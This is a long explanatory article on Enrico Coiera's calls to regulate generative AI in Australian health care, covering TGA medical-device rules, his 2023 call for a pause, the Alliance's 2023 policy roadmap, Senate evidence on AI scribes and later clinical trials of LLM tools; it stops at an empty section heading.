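# Enrico Coiera's calls to regulate generative AI in Australian medicine

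## Enrico Coiera and the rules for medical software when ChatGPT appeared

Enrico Coiera is a professor of medical informatics, the study of how health care gathers and uses information, at Macquarie University in Sydney. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has pressed Australian governments and health bodies to act on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. A doctor could put a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT for free, and no Australian body had checked the answers. In mid-2023 Coiera called for a pause in clinical use, but by July 2026 he wanted Australia to adopt medical AI faster, under rules and with more domestic control over the technology.

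Coiera had worked on computing in medicine for roughly three decades when ChatGPT appeared. He trained in medicine, earned a computer science PhD in AI, and then spent ten years at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories in Bristol, England, where he led health technology projects, according to a speaker biography from the Broad Institute, an American biomedical research centre. He is the founding director of Macquarie's Centre for Health Informatics, the longest-running academic group in its field in Australia. His textbook, *Guide to Health Informatics*, is in its third edition.

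### The Alliance and Coiera's interests

Coiera also speaks for the Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare (the Alliance), a network based at Macquarie University that he founded in 2018. *We need to chat about artificial intelligence* (Coiera, Verspoor and Hansen, 2023) put its membership at over 100 organisations: universities, companies, health services and "peak bodies", the Australian term for associations that represent a whole sector. The university now counts around 150 partners and stakeholders.

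The Alliance published its first policy roadmap in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. It drew on feedback from 152 organisations and individuals and made 24 recommendations in eight priority areas. Respondents cared most that medical AI be safe for patients and that its developers and users behave ethically. They also worried about privacy and data security, and wanted national leadership, a workforce able to build and use the tools, and a stronger local industry. Coiera and colleagues conceded in 2023 that the roadmap's recommendations still had to be put into action.

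Some of the Alliance's members develop medical AI, so its proposals come partly from firms that stand to gain from them. Coiera himself declared in the 2023 article that he is a shareholder and board member of Evidentli, a digital health company. A pause on clinical use would not obviously benefit the industry, but a local company could plausibly benefit from the public investment in Australian health AI that he argues for.

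### What a large language model does

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a generative model trained on very large amounts of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to improve its predictions slightly. The first ChatGPT model had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes of text, which Coiera and colleagues equate to about 385 million pages of Microsoft Word. People then supplied sample responses and feedback to steer it towards useful answers. When a user types a question, the model builds its reply piece by piece, adding a likely continuation of what came before.

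That basic procedure does not check the reply against the patient or the medical evidence, so a wrong dose fits into a sentence as smoothly as the right one. Coiera and two colleagues called the LLMs of 2023 "story tellers, not truth tellers", arguing that they model how people talk about the world but have no model of the world itself. Researchers disputed the claim about world models even then, but the clinical warning does not depend on it, because text can convince a reader without being correct or safe. Coiera and his colleagues also expected the technology to improve, and wrote that worries about its limits were "hostage to progress".

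Better models would not remove the whole problem, because the results also depend on the person asking. Harradine (2026), in *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a presentation from Australia's medical device regulator, cited a study in which LLMs working alone identified the right condition in 95% of cases and chose a correct course of action in 56%. When the study's participants used the same LLMs, they identified relevant conditions in fewer than 35% of scenarios and a correct course of action in fewer than 44%. Given so large a drop, a regulator can learn rather little from a model's score on test questions about how safe it is when people use it.

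### Who oversees what

No single Australian body oversees AI in medicine. The Australian Department of Health's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) describes a "mosaic" of federal and state laws. Four national bodies are most relevant to Coiera's calls for regulation.

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that counts as a device. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care writes the national standards of care that hospitals must meet to be accredited. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) and the National Boards for each profession register doctors, nurses and other practitioners and handle complaints about their conduct. The Australian Digital Health Agency runs shared infrastructure such as My Health Record, the national electronic health record,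 and publishes guidance on digital health.

A doctor who consults ChatGPT falls between these remits. The TGA does not regulate clinical practice, as Harradine set out, so the decision to use a tool is a matter for Ahpra and the doctor's employer. Ahpra and the National Boards have since applied the existing codes of conduct to AI. According to the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024), practitioners remain accountable, must understand the tool adequately, and must attend to transparency and informed consent. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) includes a warning to clinicians that evidence of safety and efficacy may lag behind use.

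Both pieces of guidance were published well after ChatGPT's release, and neither involves testing a product. Privacy law covers how developers and clinics handle patient information, but the Australian Department of Health notes that it sets no minimum testing standards for AI models. That leaves the TGA, which can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, but only if the product is a medical device.

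### How software becomes a medical device

The TGA regulates products by their intended purpose, whatever technology they use. Section 41BD of the *Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* (October 2024 version, Federal Register of Legislation) covers software that its supplier intends for use in human beings for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Under the Act, that intention is determined from the supplier's labelling, instructions for use, advertising, and technical documents describing how the product works. The list does not include how buyers actually use the product.

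The TGA's current guidance for developers gives the example of two phone apps that measure and display heart rate. One is for fitness. The maker of the other intends it to detect bradycardia or tachycardia, an abnormally slow or fast heartbeat. Only the second has a medical purpose, though the two may look much alike to users.

A developer works through the rules in three steps. The first is to check whether the software meets the definition just described. If it does, the developer checks whether the government has excluded that type of product from regulation altogether. In 2021 the TGA introduced several of these "carve-outs" for very low-risk software and for products it expected other bodies to oversee. One covers certain digital mental health tools, and the TGA is now reviewing it after 62% of respondents to a consultation said it was no longer appropriate.

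The third step is to check whether the software is exempt. Some basic clinical decision support software, which helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment, is exempt. It is still a medical device and must meet some of the requirements, but its supplier does not have to enter it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, the list of products that companies may legally supply.

Software that is a device and qualifies for neither route must be on the Register before anyone supplies it in Australia. Pre-market assessment, which checks the evidence of safety and performance, happens at this stage. Higher risk classes require more evidence, from Class I up to Class III, and in the lowest class the manufacturer can declare its own compliance. The sponsor, the Australian company or other legal entity responsible for supply, applies for the entry, and the TGA may audit the application.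 Under post-market surveillance, the sponsor must then monitor the product, report harm and cooperate in any recall.

This approach was in place when ChatGPT appeared. According to a summary by RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, earlier TGA guidance named ChatGPT and GPT-4 and applied the same rule, under which an LLM comes under the device framework if it is intended for medical use in Australia. The TGA's current page, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, keeps the intended-purpose rule and applies it to generative AI too.

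### One question, two tools

Suppose a hospital patient has a fever, a racing pulse and new confusion two days after surgery. Her doctor wants to know how likely she is to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In the first hospital, the doctor uses a sepsis tool. Its developer bought a general LLM from another company and adapted it to read the hospital's electronic records and estimate each patient's risk. The TGA gives almost exactly this example in its guidance, and says the developer becomes the manufacturer of a medical device because it has changed the general model's purpose. Unless an exclusion or exemption applies, the developer needs evidence that the tool works, and the sponsor needs an entry on the Register and must report any harm it learns of.

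In the second hospital, the doctor types the same details into ChatGPT. The underlying LLM and its answer could be the same. But if the supplier offers ChatGPT as a general assistant and makes no medical claim for it, the product does not meet the definition, and no one has to show the TGA how often it misses sepsis. The doctor has not broken device law either, but is responsible if the patient is harmed. Williams, Teague and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare software*, point out that the Act does not prohibit doctors from using even a registered device outside its approved purpose.

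The sepsis tool can also be wrong, but its maker has to know how often, and has to tell the regulator when something goes badly.

General-purpose AI, which is not sold specifically for health care, therefore escaped assessment mainly because of how its makers described it. Those descriptions can come close to claiming a medical purpose. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reported that when OpenAI launched a dedicated health service in January 2026, it stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but its marketing showed people asking about symptom relief, scans and laboratory results. Advertising is one of the four sources that determine a product's purpose under the Act, so the disclaimer alone may not exempt the service from assessment. The TGA replied that it monitors new products and may ask their owners for more information.

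The TGA now takes a harder line than the two-hospital example suggests. According to its current web page, a developer who releases an LLM for general information and then learns that people are getting diagnoses from it must either add controls that stop the health advice or withdraw the product and seek approval for the medical use. The law firm Allens reports in its commentary *Same rules, smarter tools* (2026) that this position has prompted debate, particularly for developers of general-purpose tools. OpenAI estimates that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, so it can hardly claim to be unaware of this use. A developer could argue, however, that the Act ties a product's purpose to the supplier's own words, and that users cannot turn a product into a medical device by what they type.

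Section 41BD also allows the Secretary of the health department to specify a particular piece of software as a medical device by public notice, whatever its maker intended. The three steps in the TGA's guidance for developers do not mention this power.

Enforcement has been slower than the guidance. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that clinicians frequently use AI products beyond their original scope, where nobody has validated their performance. It also noted that the TGA may lack jurisdiction over products on overseas servers, although the TGA treats software that Australians can reach through a website as supplied in Australia. In July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Harradine still listed "no regulatory visibility or oversight" among the safety concerns about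 health chatbots. At that time, the TGA was scoping its review of them.

### Coiera before ChatGPT

*AI to "completely transform" healthcare* (McBeth, 2019) reports a talk Coiera gave in Auckland in March 2019, years before ChatGPT appeared. He asked doctors to imagine an AI as a member of their multidisciplinary team, with humans still making the ethical decisions, and warned that people stop checking a system that is usually right. By September 2020 he was writing about who controls the algorithms, and he and his colleagues later cited an article from that month to show that Australia's lag in medical AI was an old problem. The systems he discussed in Auckland were mostly ones that a health service would choose and install, whereas ChatGPT needed only a web browser and had 100 million users within two months.

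## The June 2023 journal article and the call for a pause

By May 2023 at least one Australian hospital doctor had used ChatGPT to write up patient notes. The head of Perth's South Metropolitan Health Service responded on 8 May with an email telling staff to stop using AI chatbots for any work involving patient information. *ChatGPT warning issued to doctors amid calls for national regulation* (Calafiore, 2023) reported that the order went to five hospitals and that the service knew of no breach of confidentiality. The Western Australian president of the Australian Medical Association (AMA), the main body representing doctors, said the employer had no protocols when the doctor tried the tool.

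Coiera's article, "We need to chat about artificial intelligence", came out five weeks later, on 12 June, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. His co-authors were Karin Verspoor, a computing dean at RMIT University in Melbourne, and David Hansen of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. All three were founding members of the Alliance. In an interview and a university press release that same week, Coiera also called for a pause on the clinical use of untested AI, but the article does not mention a pause.

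### The argument of the article

The article begins with the contrast between story tellers and truth tellers, which Coiera had used months earlier in *Episode 545 AI and Pandemics* of the Canadian podcast To Save the World. Coiera and colleagues noted that Epic, an American company whose electronic records cover more than 305 million patients, had already agreed with Microsoft to build GPT-4 into its software. They also expected LLMs to power AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical record, and chatbots that answer a question directly instead of returning a list of documents.

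Their clinical worry was that a chatbot could give wrong advice. It could lead a patient to delay seeking care, trigger self-harm or recommend the wrong management, and it might answer patients' questions even if nobody had designed it to. The study they cited for these harms dates from 2020, so it tested an older generation of conversational software. In mid-2023 there was little evidence to cite about ChatGPT itself, and they predicted a "deluge" of papers either expressing amazement at LLMs or showing their obvious limits.

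They expected the technology to make fewer such errors as it improved, so they gave more weight to unplanned consequences like those of social media. Few people at the time of the Arab Spring, the uprisings of the early 2010s that protesters organised partly online, foresaw how soon others would use the same platforms to spread falsehoods. The authors argued that algorithmic manipulation had since swung elections and created a global antivaccination movement. The article gives no source for this strong claim, and opposition to vaccines is much older than Facebook. It is easier to accept the narrower point that LLMs make convincing misinformation easy to produce, and that a surge of false messages during a flood, heatwave or pandemic could cause panic and swamp health services.

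The last part of the article, on government, said that Australia had no national framework for training a workforce to use AI, regulating its safety overall, developing an industry or directing research money. Existing policy dealt mostly with AI in clinical devices and avoided general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Some professional colleges had moved faster, and the radiologists' college had published ethical principles in 2019. The article also called for "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning the ability to produce or modify AI in Australia, and warned that an already stretched health system could not retrain staff and redesign its work without new investment.

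They ended by saying it was time for "urgent national engagement". This demand was vague, because they named no law to change, no regulator that should act and no deadline. The closest thing to a plan was the Alliance's own 2021 roadmap.

### The pause

Coiera was more specific in the press. In The Medical Republic's *We're not ready to use AI in healthcare*, he said the health sector should hit a collective "pause button" on generative AI until it understood the privacy and safety problems and had clear remedies for them.

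His first reason was privacy. Whatever a doctor typed into ChatGPT went to an overseas server, where Australian rules on sharing it did not apply. He suggested that a secure server in Australia might solve this. His second reason was that nobody had tested the tools for clinical decisions. "We don't know if it's safe or not. It might be fantastic," he said. He accepted that a doctor would usually recognise and ignore wrong information, but he thought that with enough use, some error would get past a doctor and harm a patient.

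Coiera said he was not against the technology, which he called exciting and expected to bring benefits. He wanted it to meet the standard that the TGA applies to other medical technology, and described this as "pretty simple". It was legally more complicated because OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT for a medical purpose. Applying the standard would have meant either treating a general-purpose product as a medical device or asking hospitals and clinics to refuse tools that the TGA had not assessed.

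The second route is closer to what Coiera asked for in RMIT's press release of 15 June, *Australia unprepared for AI in healthcare*. He called for a pause on "non-medical grade AI in clinical practice" and said that nobody had tested systems such as ChatGPT for safe use in any aspect of patient care. Some of the coverage confused the press release with the journal article. McDonald (2023), in *Europe's AI Act and ChatGPT in healthcare*, attributed the call for a pause to the article and all three of its authors, although the words were Coiera's.

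On 20 June, Verspoor, Hansen and Coiera (2023) explained the term "medical grade" in *AI is already being used in health care*. It describes a tool supported by evidence collected under real conditions before anyone uses it on patients. The evidence also has to carry over from one place to another. For example, they said doctors should trial a tool built on a New York hospital's past records on live patient data in Broome, a remote town in Western Australia, before trusting it there. Randomised controlled trials would be the gold standard. They also wanted standards for any AI that affects diagnosis or treatment, and training to help clinicians judge whether a tool is ready for routine care.

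Coiera's advice went further than the law requires. In the press release he treated medical-grade AI as the kind the TGA regulates, but the lowest-risk devices can get onto the Register based only on their makers' assurances, without a randomised trial. A hospital following his advice would have had to decide whether to accept registration alone or also ask for trial results.

The pause also would not have addressed much of what the article had warned about. It would have bound doctors and hospitals, but the article's clinical examples were mostly of patients getting bad advice from a chatbot, which they could do at home. A pause in clinics would also have done nothing about misinformation, which Coiera had called his "biggest worry" on the podcast. It could have prevented incidents like the one in Perth, where a doctor put patient information into a tool that the employer had not assessed,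 but the health service had stopped that practice with one email.

### The replies

None of the bodies that The Medical Republic quoted endorsed a pause. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners said GPs must be involved in developing AI for primary care and supported appropriate regulation. The AMA advised caution. A spokesperson for the Medical Board of Australia, which registers doctors, said regulators would need to consider generative AI in the future. The federal health department and the Australian Digital Health Agency had no formal position, though the agency was following a wider discussion of AI led by the industry department. The outlet also reported that the May budget had halved federal funding for AI development.

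Both doctors' groups took firmer positions within weeks, when the industry department asked for comment on AI regulation. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *AI regulation essential to keep patients safe* (2023), the GPs' college wanted mandatory rules scaled to risk, a body to oversee health AI, and a role for GPs in regulating and monitoring the tools they use. The AMA's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023) said Australia was behind comparable countries and its mostly voluntary approach was inadequate. The AMA classed health care as a high-risk use of AI and asked for a national governance structure. It also wanted the law to require that a human make the final clinical decision, and that this decision not be "a tick box exercise".

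The AMA agreed with Coiera about the gap in regulation, but it asked for permanent rules rather than a temporary stop and said it wanted AI adopted broadly. One of its examples supports his point about local testing. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, tend to read too high on darker skin, and dangerously low oxygen is three times more likely to go undetected in Black patients. The AMA blamed the original clinical trials for leaving out diverse groups of patients.

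Open disagreement came mostly from readers of the digital health news site Pulse+IT. McDonald had asked them whether Australia needed a national strategy for AI in health care, and 92% of respondents said yes, though the poll reflects only the readers who chose to vote. They disagreed about who should write the strategy. Several named the Alliance, many preferred government, and one wanted free-market competition within federal guidelines. Another objected that a single strategy would be out of date as soon as it was defined.

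The *Medical Journal of Australia* published a reply about training four months after the article. In a letter with the same title, Squires, Bacchi and Maddison (2023) agreed that Australia needed doctors who could contribute to AI, but said that trainee specialists who wanted those skills had to acquire them on top of their clinical training. They proposed that colleges accredit work placements in digital health, so that interested trainees could count the time towards their specialty. They did not discuss the pause.

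### What later trials found

It was reasonable for Coiera to say in June 2023 that nobody knew whether these tools were safe. Researchers have since run large randomised trials, and two from 2026 test the two situations that had worried him and his co-authors: a clinician using an LLM during a consultation, and a member of the public asking one for advice.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Most patients there see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers the tool and left 51 without it, then followed 9,691 patients. AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model as the officer types, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines, and shows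 a red warning if it detects a serious problem.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result slightly favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. However, the officers with AI Consult kept better records, and expert reviewers were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

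An earlier study at the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. It compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But their patients were about as likely as other patients to say afterwards that they felt no better. Several authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, whereas outside researchers led the randomised trial, which is the better guide to whether patients benefit.

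Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to AI Consult. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The more common problem in Nairobi was that officers ignored good advice, whereas Coiera had assumed that doctors would usually ignore bad advice. The officers fully followed the red warnings in only a fifth of cases, and the experts thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow the warnings were unjustified.

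The trial was too small to rule out rare harms of the kind Coiera described, where an error eventually slips through. If the tool seriously injured one patient in 10,000, there would probably have been no such injury among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group. The researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Members of the public did worse with LLMs than the clinicians in Nairobi did. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the figures that Australia's regulator now cites on the gap between what LLMs can do alone and what people achieve with them. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each one descriptions of an illness written by doctors. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from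 self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different LLM, and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

The people without an LLM had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups were about equally accurate at choosing what to do, and most of their answers were wrong. The transcripts partly explain this. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The LLMs still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

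Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which a second LLM played the patient predicted these failures. According to a University of Oxford statement quoted in mivision's *ai health chatbots risky* (2026), AI systems need rigorous testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. Coiera had asked for much the same in 2023.

The Oxford participants used models from 2024 and read about invented patients, so current models might do better with people who are actually ill. The evidence is mixed on the article's remark that such concerns are "hostage to progress". In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers rated answers from real health conversations in four countries of the Global South and found that safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. The newest model they assessed, GPT-5.2, did worse in India and Nigeria.

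Tools built for one job look more promising. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment, in an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated the purpose-built versions more comprehensive than a basic chatbot and about as safe. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people safer.

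These results support the demand for testing more than the call for a pause. Penda began using an early version of its tool in February 2024 and checked 100 cases for harm. It then redesigned the tool because clinicians were using it in only about 60% of visits. The randomised trial began in April 2025. A strict ban on clinical use would have prevented all of this work, but a pause that exempted supervised testing would have allowed it. Coiera said that somebody had to test the tools, but he did not say how testing could continue during a pause. Under the standard that he, Verspoor and Hansen set with their Broome example, the Nairobi result would also have to be repeated in Australia before doctors there relied on it.

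## The 2023 roadmap, the Senate evidence and the government's response

Two months after calling for a pause, Coiera brought together many of the officials who could have ordered one at a workshop in Sydney on 15 August 2023. According to Macquarie University's *Call for responsible use of AI in healthcare*, the federal industry department and the federal, state and territory health departments met regulators, researchers and companies there. Over 30 peak bodies sent representatives. Coiera repeated his warning about untested LLMs, but also said the Alliance was developing policies to support companies that bring AI into health care.

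He launched the resulting roadmap in Melbourne on 22 November. According to Macquarie University's *Digital health experts recommend establishment of a National AI in Healthcare Council* (2023), he said Australia needed to "urgently prioritise the governance of AI in healthcare" to protect patients and support its digital health sector. The Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare's *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes 16 recommendations: five on safety, two on the workforce, three on consumers, five on industry and one on research. It is much more specific about which bodies should act than the June article, and it does not ask for a pause.

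### The safety proposals

The Alliance's first recommendation was a National AI in Healthcare Council. The TGA, the Australian Digital Health Agency and the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care each had part of the responsibility, and the Alliance argued that they could find the gaps and overlaps only by working together. Government would lead the Council, whose members would include those three agencies, the state and federal health departments, the industry department, Aboriginal community-controlled health services, consumers, professional bodies and companies. The Alliance gave the Council a coordinating role but no power to approve or ban products.

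The Alliance next proposed that, before selling their algorithms, vendors should give regulators rigorous evidence that they perform well in real-world settings, including a "model portability assessment". This took up Coiera's earlier point that a tool which works in New York may not work in Broome. Vendors would have to disclose which populations they had used to train and test the model. The assessment would then check the model's performance for biases and whether the model suited the patients and health services that would use it. The Alliance did not say how much worse a model could perform in a new place and still pass.

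The Productivity Commission (2024), the government's independent economic adviser, later gave the example of an AI tool that learns the best time to discharge patients from American records. The tool could mislead staff on an Australian ward, because American patients often leave hospital earlier to go to a rehabilitation facility.

For products already in use, the Alliance wanted to link the incident reporting systems of the states, primary care and consumers to the TGA's. Suppose a tool that drafts clinical notes sometimes drops the word "no" from "no chest pain". If a GP, a hospital in another state and a patient each reported one case, each would look like a one-off slip unless somebody could see all three reports together. The Alliance expected reports to grow in number and complexity, and asked for more money to handle them.

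It also proposed that health organisations using AI must meet minimum standards to be accredited. Assessors would look at cybersecurity, how an organisation uses patient data to train or adjust AI, and how it deploys and maintains its tools. This could help with general-purpose AI, because accreditation applies to the hospital regardless of the supplier's stated purpose for its product. A hospital might have to account for its doctors' use of ChatGPT even if the TGA did not regulate it. Like the pause, accreditation would not protect patients using chatbots at home.

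The fourth recommendation was the closest to Coiera's earlier call for a pause. The Alliance asked that clinicians be urgently told to be cautious with generative AI that is "untested or unregulated for clinical settings", including when preparing clinical documentation. This was much weaker than a pause, since a cautious doctor could keep using the tool. It was also easier to carry out, and it covered AI scribes, which many people would have regarded as office software. The remaining safety recommendation was a national ethics framework to support the use of AI in routine care.

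All this would cost companies money. The Alliance cited American figures from 2010 suggesting that regulation can account for more than 75% of the cost of developing a medical technology product. It asked the government to consider extending research tax incentives to compliance costs, and to fund a national centre that would help smaller firms bring products to market. It also wanted more research. None of 84 randomised trials of clinical AI published internationally between 2018 and 2023 took place in Australia.

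### The case against "certify once"

More broadly, the Alliance complained that regulators had designed their approach more than 30 years earlier for technology that did one thing and behaved predictably. It called this approach a "certify once" model and wanted oversight to continue for as long as an AI system kept changing.

After a regulator has assessed an AI product, the vendor may update the model, or a health service may adjust it to suit local patients. The Alliance expected many services to make such adjustments, because they are a common way to deal with biased training data. But the regulator has not assessed the adjusted version, so the service can rely less on the original certificate.

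The sponsor of a medical device in Australia already has duties after sale, so "certify once" is a little unfair to Australian law. But those duties work only if somebody notices harm and tells the sponsor. Coiera put the argument more carefully to the Senate in 2024. He said the TGA's work was essentially pre-market but generative AI would keep changing, so some of the later checking might belong with accreditation.

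### AI scribes at the Senate hearing

Coiera gave that evidence in Canberra on 17 July 2024, to a Senate committee inquiring into the adoption of AI. He appeared in a private capacity, and the Alliance made its own submission. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Doctors call for AI rules to prevent medical mistakes* that he also gave the inquiry the roadmap's 16 recommendations. She calls the proposed Council a national "authority", which makes it sound more powerful than the Alliance intended.

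Coiera told the senators that AI was already in routine use and that GPs used AI scribes every day. Keith McNeill, a senior South Australian health official, said younger doctors were using ChatGPT to write discharge summaries and "they're just not telling us". Neither man wanted to stop the use of AI. McNeill asked for guardrails so that people could use it safely, and Coiera predicted a revolution in matching drugs to patients.

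Farah Magrabi, a Macquarie University professor who worked with Coiera on the roadmap, explained that nobody was checking the scribes because software that only keeps records is not a medical device under the TGA's rules. In The Medical Republic's *Tensions over responsibility for AI guard rails*, she said that GPs could get these products but there was "no data on how well or how badly they perform". She thought the TGA's statement about generative AI that May had gone as far as the law allowed. She and Coiera wanted Parliament to extend the TGA's remit.

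The legal distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds. Unlike a paper record written by a doctor, a scribe's note is selected from the conversation and worded by the software. If the scribe leaves out an allergy, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong drug, even though the scribe never recommended a treatment. Doctors can correct the draft, but Coiera had warned years earlier that people stop checking a system that is usually right. The University of Adelaide told the health department that scribes can look very low-risk and become riskier over time.

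The exclusion continued after the hearing, according to a presentation by Megan Prictor that cites guidance from 2025. She reported that the TGA still treated scribes as record-keeping tools unless they gave diagnostic or treatment advice, which meant they had to be on the Register. She thought the TGA misunderstood the products, because a scribe analyses and interprets a conversation even if it offers no advice. She also found that official guidance overwhelmingly made clinicians and health services responsible for safe use. GPs can check a note against their memory of the consultation, but they have no practical way to measure how often the product makes errors across thousands of clinics.

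### Disagreements about new rules

The AMA supported the roadmap in principle but had doubts about the Council. Michael Bonning, a member of its federal council, told the senators that the TGA already had legal responsibility for medical devices, and that it would be hard to remove some of its tasks and leave others. He expected the line between medical device software and other AI to blur further. Coiera replied that the aim was to bring the right people together without "creating something large and complex". This partly addressed Bonning's concern, since the TGA would have kept its powers and joined the Council. But Coiera did not explain who would decide when two agencies disagreed about a product.

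The AMA was at least as worried as Coiera about moving too fast. In the *AMA submission to Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), it warned that rushed or unregulated adoption could lead to too much automated decision-making, unclear liability, worse outcomes for some groups of patients and misuse of their information. That October, in the *AMA submission to the Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024) review, it told the health department that the clinical and social implications of AI were still largely unknown.

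Before the roadmap appeared, the Digital Health CRC, a research body funded by government, industry and universities, had opposed any new regulator. In its *Response to The Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2023), it supported the Alliance's call for a national strategy but wanted the health department to run it with the TGA and the Australian Digital Health Agency. It also wanted government to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology, because models change faster than anyone can gather evidence about their risks. It opposed bans on types of AI but supported banning products that failed the quality standards for a given use.

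This is closer to Coiera's position than it may sound. If the rules depended on how a tool was used, a doctor who asked ChatGPT for a diagnosis would be using a diagnostic tool, whatever OpenAI said it was for. The CRC also accepted that some models have harmful features regardless of anyone's intentions, so regulators would have to look at the technology itself to some extent. It later supported the work on the 2023 roadmap, including the Council.

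The Productivity Commission was more sceptical of new rules. In its submission to the health department's review, it argued that existing regulation already covered most of the risks and warned that "alarmist" approaches could discourage useful AI. It proposed that governments first check whether current laws and regulators can manage a risk, then clarify or amend those laws if they cannot, and write new ones only as a last resort. It said any new rules should apply to all technologies, because rules for one kind of AI would soon be out of date. It also argued that, because most medical software companies sell across borders, unusual Australian requirements might lead some of them not to supply the country. The Commission suggested that Australia might do best to wait for other countries to legislate and then align with them.

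The protections the Commission listed included negligence, consumer and privacy law, professional codes, accreditation and the TGA's rules. These offer limited protection against problems with AI scribes. The TGA covers only "some AI software", as the Commission acknowledged, and most of the other protections either make the doctor responsible or help patients after something has gone wrong. None of them would have produced the performance data that Magrabi said was missing. Extending the TGA's remit to scribes would fit the Commission's second step, so the Commission and Coiera disagreed mainly about urgency. GPs were already using scribes every day, which weakened the case for waiting for foreign laws.

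Technology companies at the hearing also warned about Australia acting alone. David Hohnke of the software firm Nuvento said Australian rules should work alongside those of Europe and the United States, or people would ignore them and put their documents into ChatGPT anyway. Michael Gately of Trellis Data objected to making developers pay for creative work or reveal their data sources because he thought this would handicap local firms. His objection has little bearing on clinical testing, though the Alliance's portability assessment would have required some disclosure about training data. David Masters of Atlassian, a much larger Australian software company, thought the country had room to set standards.

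### The government's response

A week after the launch, a health department spokesperson told The Medical Republic (*Lukewarm DoHAC response to AI Roadmap*) that the department welcomed the roadmap and supported the Alliance's work. Asked which of the 16 recommendations were short-term priorities, the spokesperson named none and said that elements of them were already under way. Coiera said he was encouraged that nobody had called the roadmap the wrong idea, and hoped for "some real commitment in the next budget". The 2024–25 budget included money for health care and AI, but it was for a review of the law.

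The Senate committee reported in November 2024. It found broad agreement that current arrangements could not manage the risks of AI in health care, and widespread support for strong, risk-based regulation. But its discussion of health care led to no recommendation for the sector. The discussion drew on the AMA, nurses' unions, radiologists and the health department, but did not cite Coiera or Magrabi or mention the proposed Council.

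In March 2025, the Australian Department of Health finished its legal review, which took the Alliance's roadmap into account. It received 69 formal written submissions, including one from the Alliance that the final report does not quote. Over 70% of those who answered the question wanted an Australian body dedicated to overseeing AI in health care, and 93% of submissions said that AI errors should be reported. Only interested people and organisations responded, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion, but they show that Coiera's main proposals had support well beyond the Alliance.

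The department concluded that the health laws it administers could largely accommodate AI, with minor amendments. It agreed that the sector needed national policy leadership and better guidance, but did not propose a Council. The TGA's rules for medical software were outside the review's scope, but the department identified scribes and some wearable products as a gap in those rules. It suggested that "mandatory guardrails", economy-wide requirements for high-risk AI that the industry department had proposed in September 2024, could fill the gap.

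Those guardrails were no longer in the government's plans by the time it replied to the Senate committee, 16 months after the committee reported. The Australian Government (2026) said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and its reply does not mention mandatory guardrails. It promised a new AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but the institute would not be a regulator. On health care, the reply mostly referred readers to the reviews by the health department and the TGA. It proposed nothing to replace the guardrails, although the health department had left the regulation of scribes to them.

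### Progress on the 16 recommendations

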